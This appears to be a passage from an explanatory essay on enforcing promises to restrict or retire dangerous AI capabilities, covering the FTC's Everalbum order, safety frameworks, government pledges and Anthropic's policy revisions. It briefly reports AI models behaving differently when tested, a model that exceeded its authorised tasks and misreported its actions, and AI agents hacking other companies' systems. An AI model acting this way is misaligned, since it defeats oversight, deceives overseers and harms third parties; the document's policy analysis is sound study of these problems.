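# Enforcing promises to restrict or retire dangerous AI capabilities, and who answers when they are broken

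## What enforcing a promise to limit AI requires

AI developers and governments sometimes promise to withhold, limit or shut down an AI capability they regard as dangerous. Developers usually do so in a safety framework, a published document that sets out which capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The first one appeared in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the research organisation that proposed the idea. Enforcing such a promise means making whoever made it keep it when they would rather drop it, and how far anyone can do that varies greatly.

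In April 2026 the US developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the company as saying, "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available". In the model's *System Card* (2026), which reports its test results, Anthropic gave those hacking skills as the main reason for withholding the model, and added in a footnote that its safety framework had not required the decision.

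The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, alleged that Everalbum, a Californian company with a photo-storage app, had misled users about face recognition and kept photos it had promised to delete. Everalbum settled in 2021 without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave it ninety days to delete every model it had developed with its users' biometric data and required it to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. A consent order is a settlement with a regulator that binds a company to stated conduct, with penalties for each violation. This one lasts at least twenty years. By contrast, nothing in Anthropic's framework would have stopped Anthropic from changing its mind about Mythos Preview the next day.

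### Restriction and retirement

Anthropic's decision was a restriction, which limits who may use a capability, for what, or under which safeguards, while the capability continues to exist. The model kept running inside the company and at partner organisations, which could use it only for cybersecurity. The FTC demanded retirement, which means shutting down or deleting a system to end a capability permanently.

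It is hard to verify that an AI model has been retired, because copies can survive. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model on suitable hardware. Copies may exist on a backup disk, a partner's server and a former employee's laptop at once, and each works as well as the original. An inspector who watches an engineer delete one copy learns nothing about the others. The FTC could not confirm that Everalbum had no copies left either, so it required the company to confirm the deletion under penalty of perjury.

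Deleting a model also leaves the developer able to rebuild it. A writer on LexBlog, commenting on the FTC's Everalbum order, estimated that a large company could rebuild deleted models in days or weeks. That estimate concerned ordinary commercial models that cost at most millions of dollars to train, and it is surely too short for a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems). But a developer that has trained a model once still has the staff who know how. The order also allowed Everalbum to train new face-recognition models if it first obtained users' consent.

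A developer cannot recall model weights once it has published them. Nobody has a list of the people who hold copies, and an order against the developer does not bind them. The developer can no longer restrict the model either, because whoever runs a copy decides which safeguards to keep. This helps explain why eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison contain measures to secure model weights against theft. Those measures do not prevent distillation, in which an outsider trains a second model on the first one's answers without access to its weights.

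### The five parts of enforcement

An enforceable promise has a specific obligation, a monitor, a judge, a sanction, and an identifiable person or body that answers for it. This list extends a definition of accountability by the political scientist Mark Bovens, which Rost (2026) applied to AI in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. Bovens set three conditions: outsiders can observe the conduct, a competent body can make the responsible party justify it, and that body can impose consequences. He could assume that a duty existed and that somebody bore it, but a promise about AI may lack either.

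Rost's best example of the three conditions at work is the US Food and Drug Administration, which had authorised more than 1,250 AI-based medical devices by early 2025. Manufacturers submit evidence before sale and report failures afterwards, advisory committees examine the evidence in public, and the agency can order recalls or withdraw a product's authorisation. Rost's rating of the agency is one analyst's judgment, and most of these devices are narrow systems that the agency's reviewers can still assess for themselves.

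Halden, a hypothetical developer, promises that nobody outside the company will have access to its model H-4 until a named laboratory finds that the model refuses at least 99 per cent of a fixed list of 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks. The laboratory may inspect Halden's access logs every week. A state agency hears and rules on complaints. Halden pays $20 million for each day of forbidden access. Its chief executive signs a weekly report and is accountable for its accuracy.

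If the obligation instead read "Halden will release H-4 only when it is safe to do so", the laboratory could still read the logs, but it could not tell which entries were violations, and the agency would have no standard to apply. Parts of real frameworks have this weakness. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) objected to terms such as "significant uplift" and "uniquely enable" in the thresholds of Meta's framework, and proposed that regulators attach a fixed action to each level of risk. But a precise obligation can be incomplete. H-4 might refuse everything on the list and still help with a dangerous request that nobody thought to include.

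If the laboratory loses its access to the logs, only Halden knows who is using H-4, and outsiders learn of a violation through a leak or an accident. Ayobami complained that under the existing frameworks developers in effect report to themselves. At Google DeepMind, for instance, an internal council reviews whether the company has followed its framework. METR found some provision for accountability in all twelve frameworks, but it describes these provisions as intentions. Even good access may not be enough, because, as Rost points out, recent models can detect when someone is testing them and behave differently. If H-4 does this, the laboratory's 1,000 requests measure how it behaves in tests and perhaps little else.

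The judge is needed when the parties disagree. Suppose the laboratory finds a contractor using H-4, and Halden replies that contractors count as part of the company. Both may be sincere. Without the agency, nobody can settle the dispute, and Halden keeps acting on its own interpretation.

If the agency is restored but cannot fine Halden $20 million a day, it rules against Halden and publishes its ruling, and Halden keeps the contractor. Bad publicity may still hurt the company, though nobody set the amount in advance. A regulator can also manage without a fine if it has the power to stop the conduct directly. Governor Gavin Newsom's office proposed a system like this in November 2026, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would set the baseline standards, developers would undergo independent testing throughout training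 and deployment, and the state could order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency. These were recommendations and not yet law.

Finally, enforcement requires someone who answers for a broken promise. If Halden transfers H-4 to a new affiliate that never promised anything, or if the weekly report is signed by "the safety team", the agency has a ruling and a fine but no one to hold to them. The FTC's Everalbum order addressed both problems. It bound the company's successors, and for ten years it required the company to give a copy of the order to every officer and director, and to the managers concerned, and to collect a signed acknowledgement from each. A manager who has signed cannot easily plead ignorance later. Still, it is much easier to hold the company responsible than to blame one person for a decision in which dozens took part. Enforcement of the torture ban has long faced the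 same difficulty.

### Breach, reversal and lawful exit

Suppose that Halden's promise has all five parts but also says "Halden may revise this policy." On Monday, H-4 fails the laboratory's test. On Tuesday, Halden rewrites the rule so that its own review board does the testing. The board passes the model that afternoon, and customers start using it on Wednesday.

A breach is conduct that violates a commitment still in force, and by Wednesday Halden's old commitment was no longer in force. Tuesday's rewrite was a reversal, meaning that Halden changed the commitment so that its later conduct no longer violated it. The rewrite was also a lawful exit, which is a departure by a route that the commitment or the law provides, under any conditions attached to that route. Halden's revision clause provided the route and attached no conditions. The fault lies in the clause, because a promise that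 its maker can cancel overnight amounts to a statement of present intentions.

With slightly different wording, giving customers access on Wednesday would have been a breach. If the clause had required ninety days' notice of a change, the old rule would still have applied when they logged in. If the promise had read "if H-4 fails the test, Halden will withhold it for a year", the duty would have arisen on Monday, and a judge could well hold that Tuesday's edit came too late to remove it. Halden could also be found to have deceived people even without a breach. If they bought its products because of the old promise, and the company never meant to keep it, a later edit does not undo the misleading statement.

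All twelve company frameworks in METR's comparison provide for their own revision. Nine contain conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight contain conditions for halting its development, but in principle the company that wrote each condition can rewrite it. Everalbum could not rewrite its FTC order, which can change only through a procedure set by statute.

Some exits are conditional. Ayobami pointed to a footnote in the then-current version of Anthropic's framework, under which the company might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer reached or neared a dangerous capability without adequate safeguards of its own. This worried Ayobami, who argued that competing companies should not have the discretion to abandon safeguards. The objection is fair, but the clause was better than Halden's in one respect, because Anthropic published the condition beforehand and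 outsiders could at least argue about whether it had been met.

Nine weeks after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards that pass risky requests to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The release was not a breach, and hardly a reversal, because Anthropic's April statement concerned only Mythos Preview. In the same passage, Anthropic had said that it eventually wanted users to have models of that class once it had better safeguards. The statement contained no promise about the capability itself, so anyone who read it as one was mistaken.

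### When fear of a sanction is enough

Suppose that Halden cares only about money. Breaking the promise brings a gain G. With probability p, somebody catches the company and a sanction follows, which costs it L. The expected cost of breaking the promise is p × L, so fear of the sanction keeps the promise only if

p × L > G

Suppose a developer would gain $100 million (G) by breaking its promise and has a 10% chance of being caught (p). Its loss if caught (L) must then exceed $1 billion to deter it. Halden's penalty of $20 million a day reaches that amount only after fifty days of forbidden access.

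The probability p is the product of three factors. If the monitor notices half of all breaches, the judge rules against the company in half of those cases, and 40 per cent of the rulings end in payment, then p = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. If any factor is zero, no fine is large enough, so a promise without a monitor or a judge fails however severe the penalty on paper. Better monitoring raises p, which allows a smaller penalty. At p = 0.5, a loss of just over $200 million would be enough. Delay raises the penalty needed. If p is 0.1, the sanction arrives five years after the gain, and Halden discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, L has to exceed about $1.6 billion.

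Taking back the gain is not enough. The World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, welcomed the deletion of Everalbum's models because the company would otherwise have kept the profit from its conduct. It quoted FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra, who wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". But if a company loses exactly what it gained, L equals G, and the expected loss, p × G, is smaller than G whenever detection is less than certain. In the example, Halden would have to forfeit its $100 million and pay more than $900 million on top. Everalbum paid no fine, as the LexBlog writer noted.

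The condition leaves out several reasons a company might keep its promise. Customers may leave a company that breaks its word even if no court has ruled against it, so the total loss can be larger than any fine. Engineers who joined because of the promise may resign or talk to a journalist, which also raises p. And some managers keep promises, or hold back a model they never promised to hold back, because they think it right. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests in which the model exceeded its authorised tasks and did not always accurately disclose what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). That decision, and Anthropic's over Mythos Preview, may have come from conviction or from worry about lawsuits or bad publicity, and an outsider cannot easily tell which.

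Rivals affect G, the gain from breaking the promise. If a competitor releases a comparable model first, Halden loses customers every week it waits, so G grows. Ayobami expects careful developers to give way under this pressure. But competition could also lower G, since a capability that everyone already sells earns less for the next seller. G and L may also fall on different people. An executive who collects a bonus for the release while shareholders pay the fine may not fear a sanction that would deter the company as a whole.

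### The instruments

The cases involve eight instruments, which supply the five parts to very different degrees:

- A public pledge states an obligation and leaves the rest to reputation.
- An internal policy, such as a safety framework, adds procedures, but the company that wrote it also monitors and amends it.
- A contract gives the other party a right to sue. Anthropic's terms for its Mythos partners are an example of a restriction in this form.
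- A statute can turn a company's policy into a legal duty. California's Senate Bill 53 obliges large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it.
- Consumer-protection law applies when a company's promises mislead the public. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over a hack by its AI agents and alleged that its safety promises were deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The claims rest on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* explains. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.
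- A consent order, like Everalbum's, binds one company to detailed terms that it cannot rewrite alone.
- A treaty binds states, and often leaves it to other states to respond to a breach.
- Criminal law can send a named person to prison. It stood behind Everalbum's deletion only through the perjury clause, which punishes a false statement about the deletion and not the failure to delete.

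## Safety pledges made to governments, 2023 to 2026

Public pledges are the weakest of these instruments, and governments have repeatedly used them for frontier AI. Leading developers made one to President Biden's White House in July 2023, another to the British and South Korean governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and a third to President Trump's White House in September 2026. Developers promised to hold back a dangerous model only in the Seoul pledge.

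### The White House commitments of July 2023

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming). They also promised to share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, help users recognise AI-made audio and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, study harms to society such as bias, and build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

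Of the eight commitments, the one on red-teaming comes closest to limiting a capability. The companies promised to test whether their models could, for example, help with biological weapons or copy themselves, but they did not promise any particular response to what they found. A company could learn that a model helped people make a pathogen, say so in its public report and still release the model without breaking any of the eight commitments. The preamble mentions a duty to make products safe before introducing them to the public, but no numbered commitment requires this.

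The commitments were also narrow in scope. Those that concerned particular models covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so they did not apply to a developer's new model unless it surpassed the industry's best. When eight more companies joined in September 2023, the White House extended these commitments to any model more powerful than the company's own best.

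The document does not provide for anyone to monitor compliance, judge breaches or impose sanctions. It does not name the companies that made the commitments or any officer responsible for keeping them. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues, and the 2024 election tested that intention. FedScoop asked all 16 signatories (Apple had joined in July 2024) whether they would keep their commitments under a new president, and reported the answers in *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Only some said they would. Inflection said its commitments remained in place, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, which did not breach the pledge or have any consequences under it.

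### What the companies disclosed

Because no official body monitored the commitments, outsiders had to rely on what the companies chose to publish. In August 2025, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using the commitments' own wording, which gave 480 scores. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, journalism and outside analysis did not count. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. The team attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording. The companies had promised, for instance, to empower their trust and safety teams, and people can reasonably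 disagree about when a team is empowered.

The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple scored lowest, with 13. The seven original signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the original signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better than those of the later group. If so, the scores partly reflect what the original signatories would have done without any pledge.

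Some of the points were easy to earn. Labelling AI-made audio and images had the highest average score, 92 per cent, but half of the companies received credit for it even though they made no models that produce either. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

The lowest average, 17 per cent, was for the security of model weights. Eleven companies scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. (The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9 per cent, which cannot be right. Only five companies scored at all on these three indicators and none scored full marks, so the average cannot exceed 21 per cent.)

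A company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights. Only the commitment on public reporting required the companies to publish anything, so a company with excellent security that never wrote about it gets the same score as one with no security. Companies also have good reason not to describe their defences in detail, since this would help a thief. And some signatories largely do not develop models, so they may have had few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues concede most of this, but reply that at least one company met each of the three indicators, which suggests that the others could also have disclosed something without harm.

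That reply is fair, but it supports a complaint about transparency, not a finding of breach. The study shows that the public cannot tell whether most signatories kept this commitment. It doesn't show that the high scorers kept it either, because companies earned points for describing a practice and nobody inspected the practice.

Google and Salesforce published their own progress updates, and six of the seven original signatories described their efforts to *MIT Technology Review* in 2024. Its reporter found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on information sharing and public reporting. FedScoop cautioned that the companies may have done all of this for reasons other than the pledge.

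### The promise made in Seoul

Sixteen organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Zhipu.ai from China, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral from France and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

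Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain what the company would do on reaching one. In the fourth paragraph of the text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the organisations commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. This is a promise to forgo a capability, and it applies to building the model as well as deploying it.

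However, the company that makes the promise also sets the threshold, tests the model and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Governments contribute to the thresholds only "as appropriate". Suppose that Halden, the hypothetical developer, signs and sets its threshold at the ability to help an amateur make a nerve agent. H-4 crosses the threshold, but Halden's engineers estimate that their filters bring the risk back below it, and Halden releases the model. Nobody outside the company has a right to see the estimate or overrule it, even if the engineers were too optimistic.

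Halden could also raise the threshold. The signatories reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided that they announce the change and give their reasons. Explaining the change is a light requirement for releasing a model that the old threshold would have blocked.

The text's accountability section commits companies to assigning internal roles and responsibilities and providing the resources to carry them out. Companies also promise public transparency, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to its benefit. They should still share what they withhold from the public with trusted bodies such as their home governments, "as appropriate". On these terms, a government could monitor a company fairly well if the company cooperated, but would have no power to compel it to do so.

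At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Three of the four had not yet provided that access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

### Grading the frameworks

Outsiders could at least read the promises of the twelve companies that had published frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded all twelve for SaferAI, a research group. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which covered how a company identifies, measures and responds to risks and who inside the company is in charge. They gave a score, supporting quotations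 and reasons for each company on each criterion, 780 scores in all.

The median score was 18 per cent, with Anthropic highest at 34 and Cohere lowest at 8. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent if it copied the best practice that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. This figure is useful because a company can dismiss a nuclear industry standard as unsuited to a young technology more easily than it can dismiss a measure that a direct competitor has already promised to take. The gap between the combined best practices and the median company was widest in governance, at 75 per cent against 20. Seven of the twelve, for instance, scored zero on internal audit.

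The study also suggests that the Seoul promise would be hard to enforce, because even if a judge were appointed, they could seldom find a breach of the companies' frameworks. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it will accept, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" that nobody can measure. Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and often left unclear who would make the final decision. Several measured a model's risk against what competitors had already released, so if one company lowered its standards, the others could follow without rewriting their frameworks.

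These grades measure what companies wrote, not what they did, so a careful company with a thin framework can score poorly. The scoring involved judgment, as the researchers acknowledge, and the benchmark came from an earlier paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on this study. A different benchmark would have produced different percentages, though probably no reasonable one would count "may consider" as a firm commitment.

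Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks in later versions without a clear justification. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, made the same complaint in the July 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, which grades companies on a wider range of safety practices. Anthropic's change to its promise to pause development is a prominent example. A company may have a good reason to revise its framework, such as dropping a measure that turned out to be useless. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision is justified without a log of changes and reasons, which the Seoul text in effect requires.

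### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public and called the release experimental. About three weeks later it published the model card, a short document on the model's abilities and safety tests. Critics objected that the card was late and contained very little about dangerous capabilities.

In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They cited the transparency passages, in which signatories promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and explain what part outsiders such as governments play in assessing the risks. They argued that publishing a safety report after the public has the model defeats the purpose of the promise.

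Google had said in the spring that it would publish full documentation once the model left its experimental phase. It issued a longer technical report in June, when it made the model generally available. In reply to the letter, Google said that it was honouring its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, some by the UK institute and other outside testers.

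The wording of the pledge is compatible with both positions, though the critics had the better argument about its purpose. The signatories promised to assess risks before deploying a model, and Google said that it had tested this one. They also promised "public transparency" about how they carry out their commitments, but they set no deadline for it and did not define deployment. So Google could argue that an experimental release was not a full deployment, although millions of people could have used the model in the meantime. The letter asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public gains access and to commit to a timetable for its reports, which was in effect an admission that the pledge had settled neither point.

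A court or regulator could have settled what "deploy" meant, but the Seoul commitments gave nobody that power. The dispute over the accusation against Google therefore remains unresolved, and Google faced no penalty under the commitments beyond criticism.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It followed a series of incidents in which AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. The executives were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and five chief executives: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (the chipmaker Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, so Microsoft, which had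 joined both earlier pledges, made no commitments under this one.

The companies agreed to four layers of control, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length:

1. "Robust internal controls" monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".
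2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the same controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and ensures that the company acts on them.

These obligations concern procedure. The page sets no threshold at which a company must withhold a model, so it commits companies to less on this central question than the Seoul text did two years earlier. The wording on hacking comes closest to requiring a testable result. If a model breaks into another company's computers, the victim may well notice, and the developer would then have to explain how its controls could have been robust.

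The external auditor is an improvement, because neither earlier pledge required one, but the company chooses and pays the auditor. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the signatories did not agree on auditors' qualifications, standards for their independence, or any duty to publish their findings. The findings go to a committee within the company, and the accord does not specify what the committee must do about a serious finding. No federal agency supervises compliance, and there is no penalty for breaking the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". The six executives signed in person, but the duties fall on their companies, and nothing in the accord makes an executive answer for a failure.

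Existing law might still provide a penalty. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that because the promises are public, the FTC, which already had an inquiry into the AI companies under way, could punish a signatory that broke them. The argument has some force, since the FTC pursued Everalbum over its statements to users. But the FTC would have to show that a company had misled people, which is hard when the promise uses a word as vague as "robust".

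On 3 December administration officials met representatives of the six companies, with SpaceX attending for xAI, and they agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) carries the White House's account of the terms. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing the internal controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that day to review compliance.

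The dates make the accord easier to enforce than it was in September. It is easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor by a given day, so a false claim to have one would give the FTC a much simpler case than a dispute over what "robust" means. The board review is harder to enforce because companies pledged only to aim to hold a meeting, and one that aims to and fails has still kept its pledge. A signatory could also meet the December deadline by hiring an undemanding auditor on the 30th.

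Officials on a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, now follow the companies' progress. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the task force's job is to coordinate federal efforts so that America keeps its lead in the technology. That goal could conflict with monitoring the companies, since a missed deadline might require slowing down one of those on which the lead depends.

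### Whether pledges delay law

Governments can obtain pledges faster than they can pass laws. The Biden White House obtained its first set four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, long before Congress could have passed a statute. Pledges can also cover companies in several countries, and no single legislature could have bound all the companies that signed in Seoul. Lawmakers can then build on what companies have pledged. The European Union's code of practice and California's Senate Bill 53 both rely on safety frameworks, and California could hardly have required developers to follow their frameworks if none had existed. The first framework predates the Seoul summit by eight months, but the summit set a deadline for the other companies.

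The Cato Institute adds that pledges are flexible. Under the accord, a company can change its testing methods as models change, and can pick an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. This argument is good for testing methods, which go out of date quickly, but weaker for auditors, because a company that picks its own can avoid the strictest ones.

Critics fear that a pledge gives a government an excuse not to legislate, and officials have supplied some evidence for this. When Computer Weekly asked the British government in May 2024 whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones, it replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". At the signing of the 2026 accord, the US vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence'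 executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Such remarks do not show that the pledges caused the delay. Trump's administration wanted rapid development in any case, and would probably have proposed no safety law even if the six executives had made no pledge. California passed a safety law in 2025 while both earlier pledges were in place. On this evidence, pledges have done little to stop legislatures from passing laws they wanted, but they have made it easier for reluctant governments to defend inaction.

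The Biden administration described the 2023 commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. It said in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that it was moving urgently on regulation in the meantime. Three years later, the commitments had outlasted that administration, and Congress had not replaced them with a law. The 2026 accord is more tentative about legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." A legislature that took up the suggestion would have to decide who may audit a developer, what the auditor must test, who sees the report, and what happens if the board ignores it.

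## Promises that developers withdrew

Developers have also made promises that no government asked for, and later withdrew several of them. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024, Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons in February 2025, and Anthropic gave up most of its promise to pause in February 2026. The companies had written these promises themselves and kept the power to change them, so the changes were not breaches. Nobody penalised Anthropic for its reversal, but the US government did penalise it for refusing, in the same month, to drop two limits on what the military could do with its models.

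### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) published the first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company modelled it loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, set out the safeguards required for a given degree of danger. Anthropic classified its models at the time as ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help.

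Anthropic's policy committed it to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could build them faster than it could comply with the safeguards for their level. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to British government proposals, the company called this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

To decide when to pause, Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training effort, adjusted for better methods) and at least every three months. It designed the tests to give a warning somewhat before the model became dangerous. If a model set off a warning and the safeguards for the next level were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the warning had come too early, the company could write a better test, amend the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training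 could not resume until the company had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, staff would lock down its weights at once, and senior managers would decide whether to delete them.

Ordinary competition did not excuse Anthropic from these commitments. The company wrote in a footnote that equally dangerous models at other companies would not justify moving its own to a lower level, because doing so could start a "race to the bottom". It could imagine substantially loosening the restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would first consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible.

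The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the company loosened parts of the policy well before 2026. In October 2024 it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, after an internal review found that its latest tests were three days late. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define each safety level before building models of the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers those safeguards had to stop. The footnote that worried Ayobami, which allowed lower safeguards if a rival had none, also dates from this period. But version 2.2, which applied until February 2026, kept the central promise to restrict deployment and further scaling if Anthropic could not show that its safeguards met the standard.

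### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. The table compares its main clauses with those of 2023.

| Subject | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards fall behind capabilities | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | Anthropic must delay only in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors |
| Competitors with dangerous models | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | Can remove the duty to delay |
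| Safeguards for future levels | Anthropic defines ASL-4 before it trains ASL-3 models | Anthropic recommends safeguards to the whole industry and does not promise to meet them alone |
| Preparing for a pause | Anthropic manages its plans and finances so that it can afford one | No such clause |
| Regular assessment | Tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months | A risk report every three to six months |
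| Outside scrutiny | Anthropic publishes test results where possible | Outsiders review some risk reports, and check about once a year whether the company followed its procedures |
| Changing the policy | The board approves, after consulting a trust | The chief executive and a designated officer propose, and the board approves in consultation with the same trust |

Anthropic must still delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. For now, the company defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

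- Anthropic is in the lead. It has such a model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It must then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The duty ends if Anthropic stops believing that its lead is significant.
- All its competitors are careful. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of the same kind. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

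Under a weaker clause, Anthropic will also make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's markedly better safeguard if it could copy it at similar cost, but it need not delay anything.

Suppose that Anthropic has a highly capable model and cannot make the safety argument. It must wait if its nearest rival is two years behind, but it may go ahead if one careless rival is a month behind, even if nine other close rivals are careful. The duty to wait therefore does not apply in the situation that people worried about an AI race fear most. Anthropic decides for itself which situation it is in, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to know.

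Anthropic has no duty to delay less capable models. It plans to keep its ASL-3 protections on any model that could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but no clause requires a pause if those protections turn out to be inadequate. In April 2026, Anthropic added a sentence to clarify that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit (Anthropic, 2026), a freedom every company already had before safety frameworks existed.

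### Who approved the change, and what it cost

Anthropic's board had to approve the rewrite after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that appoints some of the company's directors. The trust advises on changes but cannot veto them. The 2023 policy required Anthropic to record any change in the document before acting on it, and version 3.0 requires publication on or before the day a change takes effect. Neither sets a minimum notice period. Anthropic announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect, so the public had no chance to object while the old promise was still in force.

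Two weeks before it changed the policy, Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and more subjective than it liked. This gave the company an obvious reason to want looser rules, which makes the timing look suspicious. But there is no evidence that any model had reached a level for which Anthropic lacked the safeguards, and Anthropic (2026) says one reason for the timing was that the company wanted to restructure the policy before that happened. If no model had reached that level, the duty to pause had not yet arisen, and the company withdrew its promise lawfully.

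Anthropic faced no known penalty for withdrawing the promise. The old policy gave customers no contractual right to sue, and no regulator had approved it. The visible consequences were criticism and the work of producing the reports that replaced the promise. Anthropic also covers its legal obligations in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which limits how far a law requiring developers to follow their published frameworks would apply to the Responsible Scaling Policy.

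### Whether a lone pause would help

Anthropic's case for the change rests on three premises:

1. The danger to society depends on what all AI developers do, not on one of them.
2. If a careful developer pauses and others do not, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.
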